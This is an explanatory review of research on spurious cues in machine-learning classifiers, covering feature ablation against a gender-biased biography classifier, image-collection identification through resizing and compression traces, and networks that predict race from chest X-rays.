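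This was a different remedy from deleting phrases, so it does not prove that the tribunal model switched to other giveaways, but it does mean that the model's score after retraining can't rule out such a switch. A better check would test the retrained model on documents written before the hearing, but researchers can rarely obtain these for the UK tribunal.

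## Editing a biography classifier by judging its internal features

The tribunal researchers hid suspicious phrases from their model. Another approach is to leave the text alone and switch off parts of the model, but someone first has to work out what each part responds to. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on a classifier that told nurses from professors largely by gender. They named the method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming.

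The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a collection that records each person's profession and gender. For training, Marks and colleagues used only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted profession perfectly, and the labels did not indicate which of the two the classifier should learn. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

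The classifier was a language model with one extra layer that turned its activations into an answer. The researchers built one version on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and another on Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. On the test biographies, the Pythia version got the profession right 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, where 50% would mean no connection with gender. These two figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

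### Breaking activations into features

As a language model processes a biography, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. A single position in this list, which Marks and colleagues call a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of simpler parts:

activations = *f*₁ × *v*₁ + *f*₂ × *v*₂ + … + constant + remainder

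Each *v* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f*, which is never negative, measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps the remainder small but also penalises the total of the *f* values, so most of them are zero for any one word. The Pythia autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the list, so each feature could respond to something fairly specific. On average, between 3 and 215 features were active at once, depending on the layer.

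With invented numbers, the autoencoder might break down the model's activity on the word "she" into 5 times a "female pronoun" feature, 2 times a "start of sentence" feature and a remainder. A researcher can switch off the pronoun feature by changing the 5 to 0 and leaving the rest unchanged. Unlike with concept scores, nobody has to name the cue before searching, because the autoencoder learns from ordinary text without a list of concepts.

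### Choosing which features to remove

There were far too many features for anyone to read, so Marks and colleagues looked for the ones that mattered most to the classifier. They measured how much switching off a feature reduced the probability of the right answer:

effect of a feature = log(probability with the feature ÷ probability without it)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They added up each feature's effects over all the words in a biography and averaged the totals across biographies. The researchers' threshold was passed by 67 features in the Pythia classifier and 46 in the Gemma classifier.

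The researchers then judged each feature themselves by looking at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words it made the language model more likely to predict. One feature responded to female words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they switched it off. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Many of the others detected only gendered pronouns or names. In all, they judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to profession and switched them off.

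As an optional last step, the researchers retrained the extra layer on the same biased biographies. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. For the rows about gender labels, they chose features or neurons by estimated effect on gender accuracy, using biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
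|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
| Features off, chosen by the researchers | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
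| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Before any retraining, choosing features by human judgement worked as well on Pythia as choosing them with the gender labels. It was also more accurate in the group where each classifier did worst, at 76.0% compared with 62.9%. This is useful because unbiased labelled data is often unavailable, and the researchers used none to choose their features. On Gemma, human judgement was 4.8 points behind the gender labels. Retraining then brought both classifiers level with ones trained on balanced biographies. This could have restored the reliance on gender, since the training data was as biased as before, but gender accuracy stayed close to 50%.

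The match on Pythia is less impressive than it sounds, because both methods chose 55 features from the same 67 and so had to agree on at least 43. The random features in the table can't have come from those 67, because removing most of the features that drive a classifier would have changed its accuracy by more than 0.1 points. That comparison shows that the search found features that matter, but not how much human judgement added. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would have been a better control. The Gemma result does suggest that individual choices can matter. The two methods had to agree on at least 40 of their 43 features, so at most three different choices account for the gap.

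Removing single neurons worked much worse than removing features. Even with the help of gender labels, it left the Pythia classifier heavily reliant on gender and made the Gemma classifier slightly worse. The neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession. Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons by eye too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In the 2024 version of the paper, they asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable some neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. Among those with the largest effects on the biography classifier, neurons averaged 36.0 and features averaged 81.5. Randomly chosen features averaged only 52.8, so the features in this experiment were unusually easy to interpret.

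### An obvious cue and informed judges

Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. The procedure allows this because the judge only has to decide whether a feature is relevant to profession. But the researchers had planted the gender cue themselves, so their experiment did not test SHIFT on a signal they didn't already know about. In the dog-breed study, knowing about possible cues made some participants more suspicious of both sound and flawed models.

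This knowledge probably made little difference for most of the 67 features. Someone who had never thought about gender would still see that a feature for "she" has nothing to do with being a nurse. It could have mattered more for borderline features, such as one that responds to mentions of family. The paper acknowledges that different people might label features differently but does not report how often the judges agreed.

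The cue was also easy to find without an autoencoder. The online post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* reports the effect of removing only some of the original 55 features from the Pythia classifier. Ten of them came from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each word but not yet taken its context into account.

| Features removed, without retraining | Profession accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
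|---|---|---|
| 10 from the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only those from later layers | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

The ten word-level features accounted for most of the effect. The paper also reports a test in which pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were deleted from the biased biographies and a new classifier was trained on the remaining text. This classifier was right 86.5% of the time at the layer that SHIFT used, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining, but it reached 93.7% at an earlier layer. SHIFT had some advantage at its own layer, but a person with a list of gendered words could do equally well by using the earlier layer. Counting words by profession would have produced that list, since nearly every "she" in the training data referred to a nurse.

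The post concludes that this dataset is too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. It notes that later studies found promising results on more complex data, though still in fairly artificial settings. It suggests trying to separate what a person wants from what merely looks good to that person, a distinction that no list of words can capture.

### What the judge does not see

The features also leave part of each activation unexplained. In the 2024 version, the remainder accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in Pythia's activations. SHIFT doesn't remove this remainder, so any cue in it would survive. This did little harm in the biography experiment, where gender accuracy fell almost to chance. But when Marks and colleagues studied how the same models match verbs to subjects, removing the remainders from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the models. The remainders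 evidently contain information the models use.

The threshold can also hide cues. If a classifier relied on a cue through hundreds of features with small effects, all of them might fall below the threshold, and no one would inspect them. Lowering the threshold would include more of them, but the judge would have many more features to check, and each might look like noise.

Even a feature that someone has inspected may not do what its description suggests. The judge sees what activates it in ordinary text and has to infer its role in the classifier. Suppose a feature responds to nursing terms, but more strongly when the nurse is a woman. The passages that activate it most would all be about nursing, so a judge would keep it, and the classifier would still rely partly on gender. Removing the 55 features showed that together they accounted for most of the reliance on gender, but it did not show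 that the researchers had judged each one correctly.

### A language model as the judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their aim was to compare autoencoders. If one separates gender from profession cleanly, removing its gender features should repair the classifier without damaging its knowledge of professions. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

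score = (accuracy after the edit − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

On this scale, the edits that Marks and colleagues made by hand would score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma before retraining.

For each feature, Claude read the five passages that activated it most and the five words it promoted most, then rated how strongly the feature related to each concept from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues rated 60 examples themselves and revised Claude's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement afterwards was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are moderate at best, and they may be too high if they were measured on the same examples used to improve the instructions. Claude's most common error was to rate a feature as unrelated to a concept when it was related.

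The scores with and without Claude's filter correlated at 0.81, so autoencoders that did well under one procedure tended to do well under the other. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as a reason to skip the filter when speed matters, although they think including it gives more confidence that the features are interpretable. The correlation is weak evidence about whether Claude's judgements were right, because a filter that did nothing would give a correlation of 1.

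The paper's other way of choosing features replaces the judge with a separate classifier trained to predict the spurious signal, such as gender, so someone must already have identified the cue and labelled examples of it. The result therefore doesn't mean that a judge is unnecessary for finding unknown cues. Claude didn't have to discover the cue either, because gender was one of the concepts it rated. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on concepts people already understand can make their evaluation miss important features.

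In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) made similar edits to a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. They removed selected features to see whether they could reduce stereotypes without impairing the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. Choosing features by their effect on the model's output reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions and preserved the model's accuracy at recognising names. For stereotypes about education, however, choosing features by their correlation with the bias worked better. SHIFT chooses features only by their effect, so for some cues a judge might never see the most useful features. The researchers also knew the biases beforehand.

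### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In 2026, several groups challenged the idea that neurons are too muddled to interpret. They used "neuron" more narrowly than Marks and colleagues did, to mean a hidden unit in a model's MLP layers, which process each word's activations separately. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that these units are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as autoencoder features. If so, an auditor may not need to train an autoencoder to get a manageable list.

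In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

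Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and to neurons whose functions are related in ways that are easy to miss. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The percentages depend on what counts as one function and which activations an auditor ignores as too weak. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

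*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model added the name "John" when the text was about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it was about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activated the neuron did not mention "John". Someone who judged the neuron's relevance from that description could easily have made the wrong decision, and SHIFT has the same risk with features.

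These results make it worth repeating the neuron experiment that Marks and colleagues abandoned, preferably on a modern model. The judges could probably name most of the neurons, and they wouldn't have to account for an autoencoder's reconstruction error, because an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. They would still need a way to inspect the model's other layers. Naming the neurons might not be enough either, since the ones that Marks and colleagues removed using gender labels also helped predict profession. It is an open question whether MLP neurons in a larger model would separate gender and profession more cleanly.

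There would also be a lot to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5% compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many in total. If nobody understands 2% to 4% of the poles in a network with a million neurons (two poles each), that leaves 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and an unknown cue could be among them.

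Even if every neuron had an accurate name, someone would still have to decide which ones a classifier should use. In a biography classifier, a neuron for "Boston" might look harmless to someone who didn't know that most of the professors in the training data came from one Boston university. A spurious cue could also be a combination of neurons that each look relevant. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A classifier's shortcut might also be spread across many neurons, and examining them individually might not reveal the cue.

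The most relevant result for unknown cues comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model. The auditor can start with the neurons that changed, without suspecting a particular behaviour.

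However, the comparison would not have exposed the gender cue in the biography classifier. Marks and colleagues trained only the extra layer, so every neuron in the Pythia language model would have been identical before and after training. The classifier relied on gender because of the weights this layer gave to information already in the model. To find that reliance, an auditor would have to measure which neurons affect the classifier's answers and judge whether each is relevant, as in SHIFT.

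## Telling image collections apart by a cue people missed

The gender cue in the biographies was easy to recognise once someone looked at the right features. When people had to guess which collection an image came from, they mostly failed despite having labelled examples to search for a cue, while even a very small network did well. Researchers still disagree about what the networks use.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) describes a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a player sees a picture and says which research collection it came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, nobody could beat chance. When people played the game at a conference in 2011, the winner got every answer right, so at least one expert found the collections of that time easy to tell apart.

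Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections. YFCC contains 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from across the web, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a network on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on others. It identified the right collection for 84.7% of them, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 25 million in a standard one, still reached 72.4%.

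### What the volunteers looked for

Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning each classified 100 pictures, with no time limit and unlimited access to the labelled training pictures. They averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. Over 2,000 answers, that average is too far above the chance rate of 33.3% to be luck, but it is far below the tiny network's accuracy. The 14 volunteers who had done computer vision research did no better than the rest. Nine of these 14 also guessed how well a network would do, and seven of the nine said 80% or 90%, so they apparently expected a signal that they could not find themselves.

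Liu and He asked the volunteers which patterns they had used. These are some of the answers, with the number of people who gave each one if it was more than one:

| Collection | Patterns that volunteers named |
|---|---|
| YFCC | people (6), scenery (3), high resolution (2), natural lighting, clutter |
| CC | cartoons (2), products, logos, furniture, low resolution |
| DataComp | white backgrounds (3), single items (2), products (2), text (2), people |

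Many of these patterns are weak evidence of which collection a picture came from. Volunteers listed people as a sign of both YFCC and DataComp, and products as a sign of both CC and DataComp. Liu and He point out that all three collections contain pictures of people. Three of the answers were about resolution, which later became the main point of dispute.

### The case that the network learned content

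Liu and He tested whether the network was using traces that people would hardly notice, such as the marks left by image compression. They trained and tested new networks on pictures altered in ways that should disrupt such traces. Accuracy was 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with heavy noise, 80.2% with strong colour changes and 78.4% with the pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

To check that the network wasn't just memorising pictures, they also trained one to tell apart three random samples from YFCC. It could memorise small samples, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. The real collections must therefore differ in some general way, though this test doesn't show whether the difference is in their content.

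Their best evidence that the network had learned about content came from freezing everything except a new final layer and training that layer to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It was right 27.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the frozen part had random weights. A network that had learned only about compression would probably not have helped much in recognising animals and vehicles. But the result is modest, since networks trained to learn general visual features reached 68% and 77% in the same test. The test also doesn't show that the network used its information about content to tell the collections apart, only that it had some.

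Liu and He acknowledge that the exact differences the network used remain largely unclear. They thought they had ruled out one shortcut, because the network saw only fixed-size crops and so could not directly use a picture's original dimensions.

### Traces of the original size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that resizing pictures to the same size doesn't remove all information about their original resolution, which differs between collections. For example, pictures about 100 pixels across come mostly from DataComp, while those about 640 pixels across come more often from CC. Making them all 224 pixels across requires enlarging the small ones and shrinking the large ones, which leaves different traces.

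Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 10, 50 and 20. A simple way to enlarge the picture is to insert the average of each neighbouring pair between them, which gives 10, 30, 50, 35 and 20. Every second value is now exactly halfway between its neighbours. A person might notice, at most, that the picture looks slightly soft, but a network can learn to detect this pattern anywhere in a picture.

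Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify which collection an image came from, with accuracies between 84% and 87%. They then generated textures without any recognisable content, 1,000 at each of two sizes, and gave them to the networks. Each network classified between 746 and 831 of the textures that started at 100 pixels as DataComp. For textures that started at 640 pixels, each classified only 226 to 260 as DataComp, and the most common answer was CC, with 493 to 571.

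This is close to an intervention test because the original size is the only planned difference between the two sets. It is good evidence that the networks respond to size when a picture has no other clues, but it does not show how much they depend on size in a photograph of a beach or a coffee mug, which has other clues.

Two further experiments are harder to interpret. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. This should weaken the traces of the original size, but it also destroys fine detail, so some of the fall may come from lost content. They also shrank each picture, enlarged it back to its original size and kept only the difference between this copy and the original. Networks trained on these differences reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly better than networks trained on the pictures. Shrinking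 a picture damages it most at sharp edges, so the differences still contain the outlines of objects, although Saleknia and Sabokrou regard them as pure traces of resizing.

### Grouping pictures by content alone

Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to measure how much the collections differ in content. They described each picture with DINOv2, a network that had learned from 142 million pictures to give similar descriptions to different crops and recolourings of the same image. A program then sorted the pictures into three groups by the similarity of their descriptions, without using the names of the collections. The researchers matched each group to a collection in the way that gave the highest score.

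The groups matched the collections for 46.95% of the pictures. A classifier that Saleknia and Sabokrou trained on the same descriptions, labeled with the names of the collections, was right 66.9% of the time. They conclude that most of the apparent difference in content disappears without this training, and they call the 46.95% near chance. That description is a stretch, because 46.95% is almost 14 points above the 33.3% expected by chance and slightly higher than the volunteers' average. The correctly grouped pictures also had clear themes: people and indoor scenes in CC, products and graphics in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC. Several volunteers had named similar themes.

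The measure can also miss real differences, because its groups reflect whatever varies most among the pictures. Suppose two collections each consist half of dogs and half of cars, but the dogs wear collars and the cars have drivers only in the first. A program that sorts the pictures into two groups will probably separate dogs from cars, which matches the collections only 50% of the time. Someone who knew to look for collars and drivers could tell the collections apart every time from content alone. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten groups and found little improvement, but web collections contain far more than ten kinds of picture.

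In one of their own checks, they made sharper, higher-resolution copies of DataComp pictures and tried to separate the copies from the originals. Grouping scored 50.01%, which is chance, while a classifier trained on the same descriptions scored 76.6%. They interpret this as a sign that grouping ignores superficial traces. But it also means that grouping can miss a difference that the descriptions contain, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the missed differences are superficial. DINOv2 may also discard some information about how closely a photographer framed the subject, because it was trained to ignore how a picture is cropped. Many people would count that framing as content.

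### Weighing size against content

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had already tested content more directly. They converted pictures from the same three collections into other forms and trained a new classifier on each.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map showing what kind of thing fills each area | 69.8% |
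| Paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| Sentence describing the picture | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| List of objects present | about 52% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The paragraphs are the most useful comparison because a written description has no pixels to carry traces of resizing. The program that wrote them might have described small, blurry pictures more vaguely, but this is unlikely to explain a score of twice chance. Content alone is therefore enough to identify the collection about two times in three, so the grouping score greatly understates the difference.

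The volunteers could see everything that the paragraphs described, so invisible traces can't fully explain why they did so much worse than the network. Even a classifier that used only the average colour of a picture, which anyone can see, scored higher than they did. YFCC pictures tend to be darker than the others, for example, but only one volunteer mentioned this. People may be poor at learning many weak tendencies from a limited number of examples. Similarly, after reading 120 captions from each collection, the language model GPT-4o identified the source of new ones only 52.9% of the time.

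Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at about 80% when they cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them, so a network evidently doesn't need to see whole objects. Traces of resizing would survive the shuffling, but so would the flat colours of a logo or the texture of leaves. Liu and He shrank every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which is smaller than a typical small picture from DataComp. Few traces of enlargement should survive that, yet accuracy was still 78.4%, which suggests that the network didn't depend on them. Saleknia and Sabokrou object that the alterations Liu and He used are largely ineffective against traces of the original size, but this objection is less convincing for the 64-pixel test because it shrinks the pictures.

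The two accounts are also compatible, because most of these experiments trained a new network on the altered pictures. They show that outlines, descriptions and traces of resizing are each informative, but not which of them the original network used to reach 84.7% accuracy. The textures provide more direct evidence of reliance, though for networks trained on 10,000 pictures from each collection instead of a million. I think the networks most likely use both size and content, in proportions that nobody has measured. A better test would be to resize real photographs from one collection to sizes typical of another and measure how often an already trained network changes its answer.

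Whether size counts as a spurious cue depends on the purpose of the game. Size is a good clue for someone who only wants to know where a picture came from, but it is a shortcut when researchers use a network's accuracy to measure how differently the collections portray the world.

### Compression and camera settings in ordinary classifiers

Similar traces can affect networks that people use to recognise objects. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks that convert pictures into numerical descriptions. Simple classifiers given only these descriptions could often identify how strongly a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time for some networks trained to match pictures with captions, such as versions of CLIP.

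To test whether camera traces mattered, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used each network to find the match for a query photograph in a collection. A network that was almost always right when the non-matching photographs came from the other type of camera could fall below 85% accuracy when they came from the same type as the query. The scenes were the same in both tests, so the networks sometimes treated two pictures as similar because of the camera.

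Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *Invisible Shortcuts*. Photographers and websites treat different subjects differently, so camera settings and compression carry some information about what a picture shows. Among 40 million web pictures with camera records, those with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between compression and class was only 0.047 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet, and networks trained on that version were consistently more sensitive to such traces. But the two versions differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

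In a controlled test, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed every ImageNet training picture with one of 22 settings. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes, then varied the share of pictures that received their class's setting instead of a random one. When the share is 100%, about 45 classes share each setting. Knowing the setting then improves the odds of guessing the class from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 45, but the network still needs information from the object to identify the class.

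A weak association between class and compression setting had no noticeable effect on accuracy with ordinary test pictures, but accuracy fell as the association became stronger. When the researchers compressed each test picture with the setting for its class, accuracy rose instead. Both tests showed the same objects, so the networks must have relied on the compression. As the association grew stronger, the networks' descriptions also contained more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to fine traces in general.

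The researchers found a similar pattern with camera settings. They trained networks to match web pictures with their captions, using three sets of 6.4 million pictures that differed in how strongly camera settings were associated with topics. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by the type of camera and the worst at recognising ImageNet objects.

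### Making a network less sensitive

Randomly altering the training pictures can reduce this sensitivity by making the traces less reliable. Adding blur made networks less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on their sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to grey reduced sensitivity to all three. Ramos and colleagues had suspected that such alterations were why networks like DINOv2 were among the least affected.

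Stojnić and colleagues also developed a correction for networks that are already trained. They add a layer that changes the network's description of each picture, and train it to stop a classifier from predicting the compression setting from the new description while keeping that description close to the original.

To measure sensitivity to compression, they label each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar descriptions. In one version of the test, pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture and all others have a different one. In the other version, the arrangement is reversed. A network that ignored compression would do equally well in both, so the gap in accuracy measures how far compression can sway it. They use the same method for resizing and a similar gap from the paired photographs for cameras. These are the results for a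 ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures:

| Change | Accuracy | Compression gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Extra random alterations | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

The gaps in the first row come from deliberately extreme arrangements, so the traces would probably affect this network less in normal use. Removing most of the sensitivity lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The added layer learned only from compression settings but also reduced the effects of resizing and cameras. This is encouraging, since BERT had relied more on one planted cue when training discouraged another.

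Networks trained with the extra alterations also did better on unusual test pictures. Accuracy on sketches, for example, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. That may have little to do with compression or cameras, because the grey, blurry pictures used in training resemble sketches.

### How the display affects what people find

Saleknia and Sabokrou also present a version of the guessing game that shows nine pictures from YFCC and CC at their correct relative sizes, next to a graph of the sizes found in each collection. They say this makes the game "almost trivial". They did not test this version on volunteers, and it uses only two collections, which are easier to tell apart than three. The sizes also overlap, so even a careful player would make mistakes. Still, the difference between a picture 100 pixels wide and one 640 pixels wide is much easier to see than the traces left after resizing.

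Other traces also become obvious when presented in a different form. Few people could tell what focal length was used by looking at a photograph of a football match, but the camera often records it as a number in the image file. Graphing these numbers for each topic would reveal the association between focal length and topic, even to someone who had never looked at the pictures.

A heat map shows this kind of cue poorly. When Zeng and colleagues applied one to their network, it highlighted a herd of elephants, a table and chair, and a pen. They took this as a hint that the network used objects, which may well be true. But traces of resizing are spread across the whole picture, so a heat map could not have singled them out even if the network had relied on them.

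When people fail to find a cue, the result therefore applies only to the form in which they saw the data. A different display might also help with some other apparent limits of human perception, such as doctors' inability to recognise a patient's race in an X-ray or people's failure to identify photographs from the few pixels that a network needs. But someone has to think of that display first. Before asking anyone to look at the pictures, developers can at least compare the labels with every property recorded in their files, including dimensions, compression and camera model. This check doesn't depend on eyesight, but it will miss any cue that isn't recorded.

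## Traits in X-rays that doctors cannot read

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical scans, although radiologists generally believe that scans don't reveal it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used patients' self-reported race as labels and defined race as a social category, not a genetic one. They compared Asian, Black and White patients, leaving out groups that had too few patients or were recorded inconsistently in the datasets.

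The main experiments used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University. The networks separated each group from the other two with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other collections. Networks trained on other kinds of scan reached an AUC of 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

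An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays had reached only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the score was low because the study trained only the final layers of a network on those X-rays.

### Whether anyone tested the doctors

The study assumes that doctors can't recognise race in these images. It cites a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that the task is almost impossible, but reports no experiment in which radiologists tried it. An earlier version, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), stated more strongly that the task "is not possible for human experts". Later papers often repeat this as fact. For example, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) calls race "imperceptible to human radiologists".

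The belief is plausible, but radiologists have had little chance to learn to tell race from X-rays. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, they usually don't know a patient's race when they read a scan, so they never find out whether a guess was right. A fair test would let them study X-rays labelled by race before testing them on new ones, as Liu and He did with volunteers and web pictures. If they still failed, that would be much better evidence that the cue is hard to see.

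### What the search ruled out

Gichoya and colleagues looked for something simpler that might explain the networks' success. They first checked how well other information about the patients predicted race. These are the AUCs for identifying Black patients:

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | up to 0.61 |
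| Age, sex, disease and build together | up to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas dimmed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Predictions from body mass index were barely better than guessing, and the networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with a similar index. That makes overall weight an unlikely explanation. But the test doesn't rule out body shape, because an X-ray also contains information about where the fat is, which the index leaves out.

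Disease is also an unlikely explanation, because the networks did about as well on X-rays with no disease finding. But a network trained on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases scored only 0.75, a drop the main text doesn't discuss. Balancing the diseases may have left far fewer training images, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

The researchers tested whether the model relied on bone density, which differs on average between Black and White patients. They dimmed the brightest areas by capping every pixel at 60% of full brightness, and the AUC hardly changed. They acknowledge that they could not check whether some bone was still visible.

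To find out whether the cue was in one part of the image, they divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares and trained networks with one square blacked out. In the 2021 version, the AUC for separating White patients from everyone else was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. This rules out a marker in one corner as the only cue. Networks trained on just one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Much of the information is therefore available in several squares, so removing one makes little difference.

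Five radiologists reviewed Grad-CAM heat maps and found no region that consistently influenced the predictions. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas of the chest X-rays, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

Gichoya and colleagues also tested coarse and fine detail separately. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad ones that form its overall shapes to narrow ones that form edges and texture. The team removed patterns from one end of this range and trained new networks on what was left. Networks trained on only the broad patterns did well until the picture was badly blurred, while those trained on only the narrow ones did well even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to four by four pixels lowered the AUC considerably, but it stayed above chance.

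These tests rule out each candidate as the only cue, but several weak cues could still work together. Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of features might be partly responsible, but they could not identify any specific one that explained the result.

### Camera position, fat and artefacts

The researchers thought differences in how staff took the X-rays were an unlikely cause. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or machine still recognised race, and the results held up on outside data. They also wrote that all patients in two of the collections had the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race".

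That presumption is doubtful. About 60% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR come from portable machines, which staff can take to patients too ill to stand. Groups that differ in how ill they are on arrival will probably also differ in how often they have portable X-rays. Data from other hospitals would not expose this cue if those hospitals had the same pattern, as happened with patients' position in the Covid study by DeGrave and colleagues.

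*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) investigated the settings used to take X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen, technical factors such as the direction of the view were major contributors to the AI's recognition of race, though they don't give a share. They also cite work that identified race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, without the pixels' positions. Both exposure settings and a patient's build could affect such a count.

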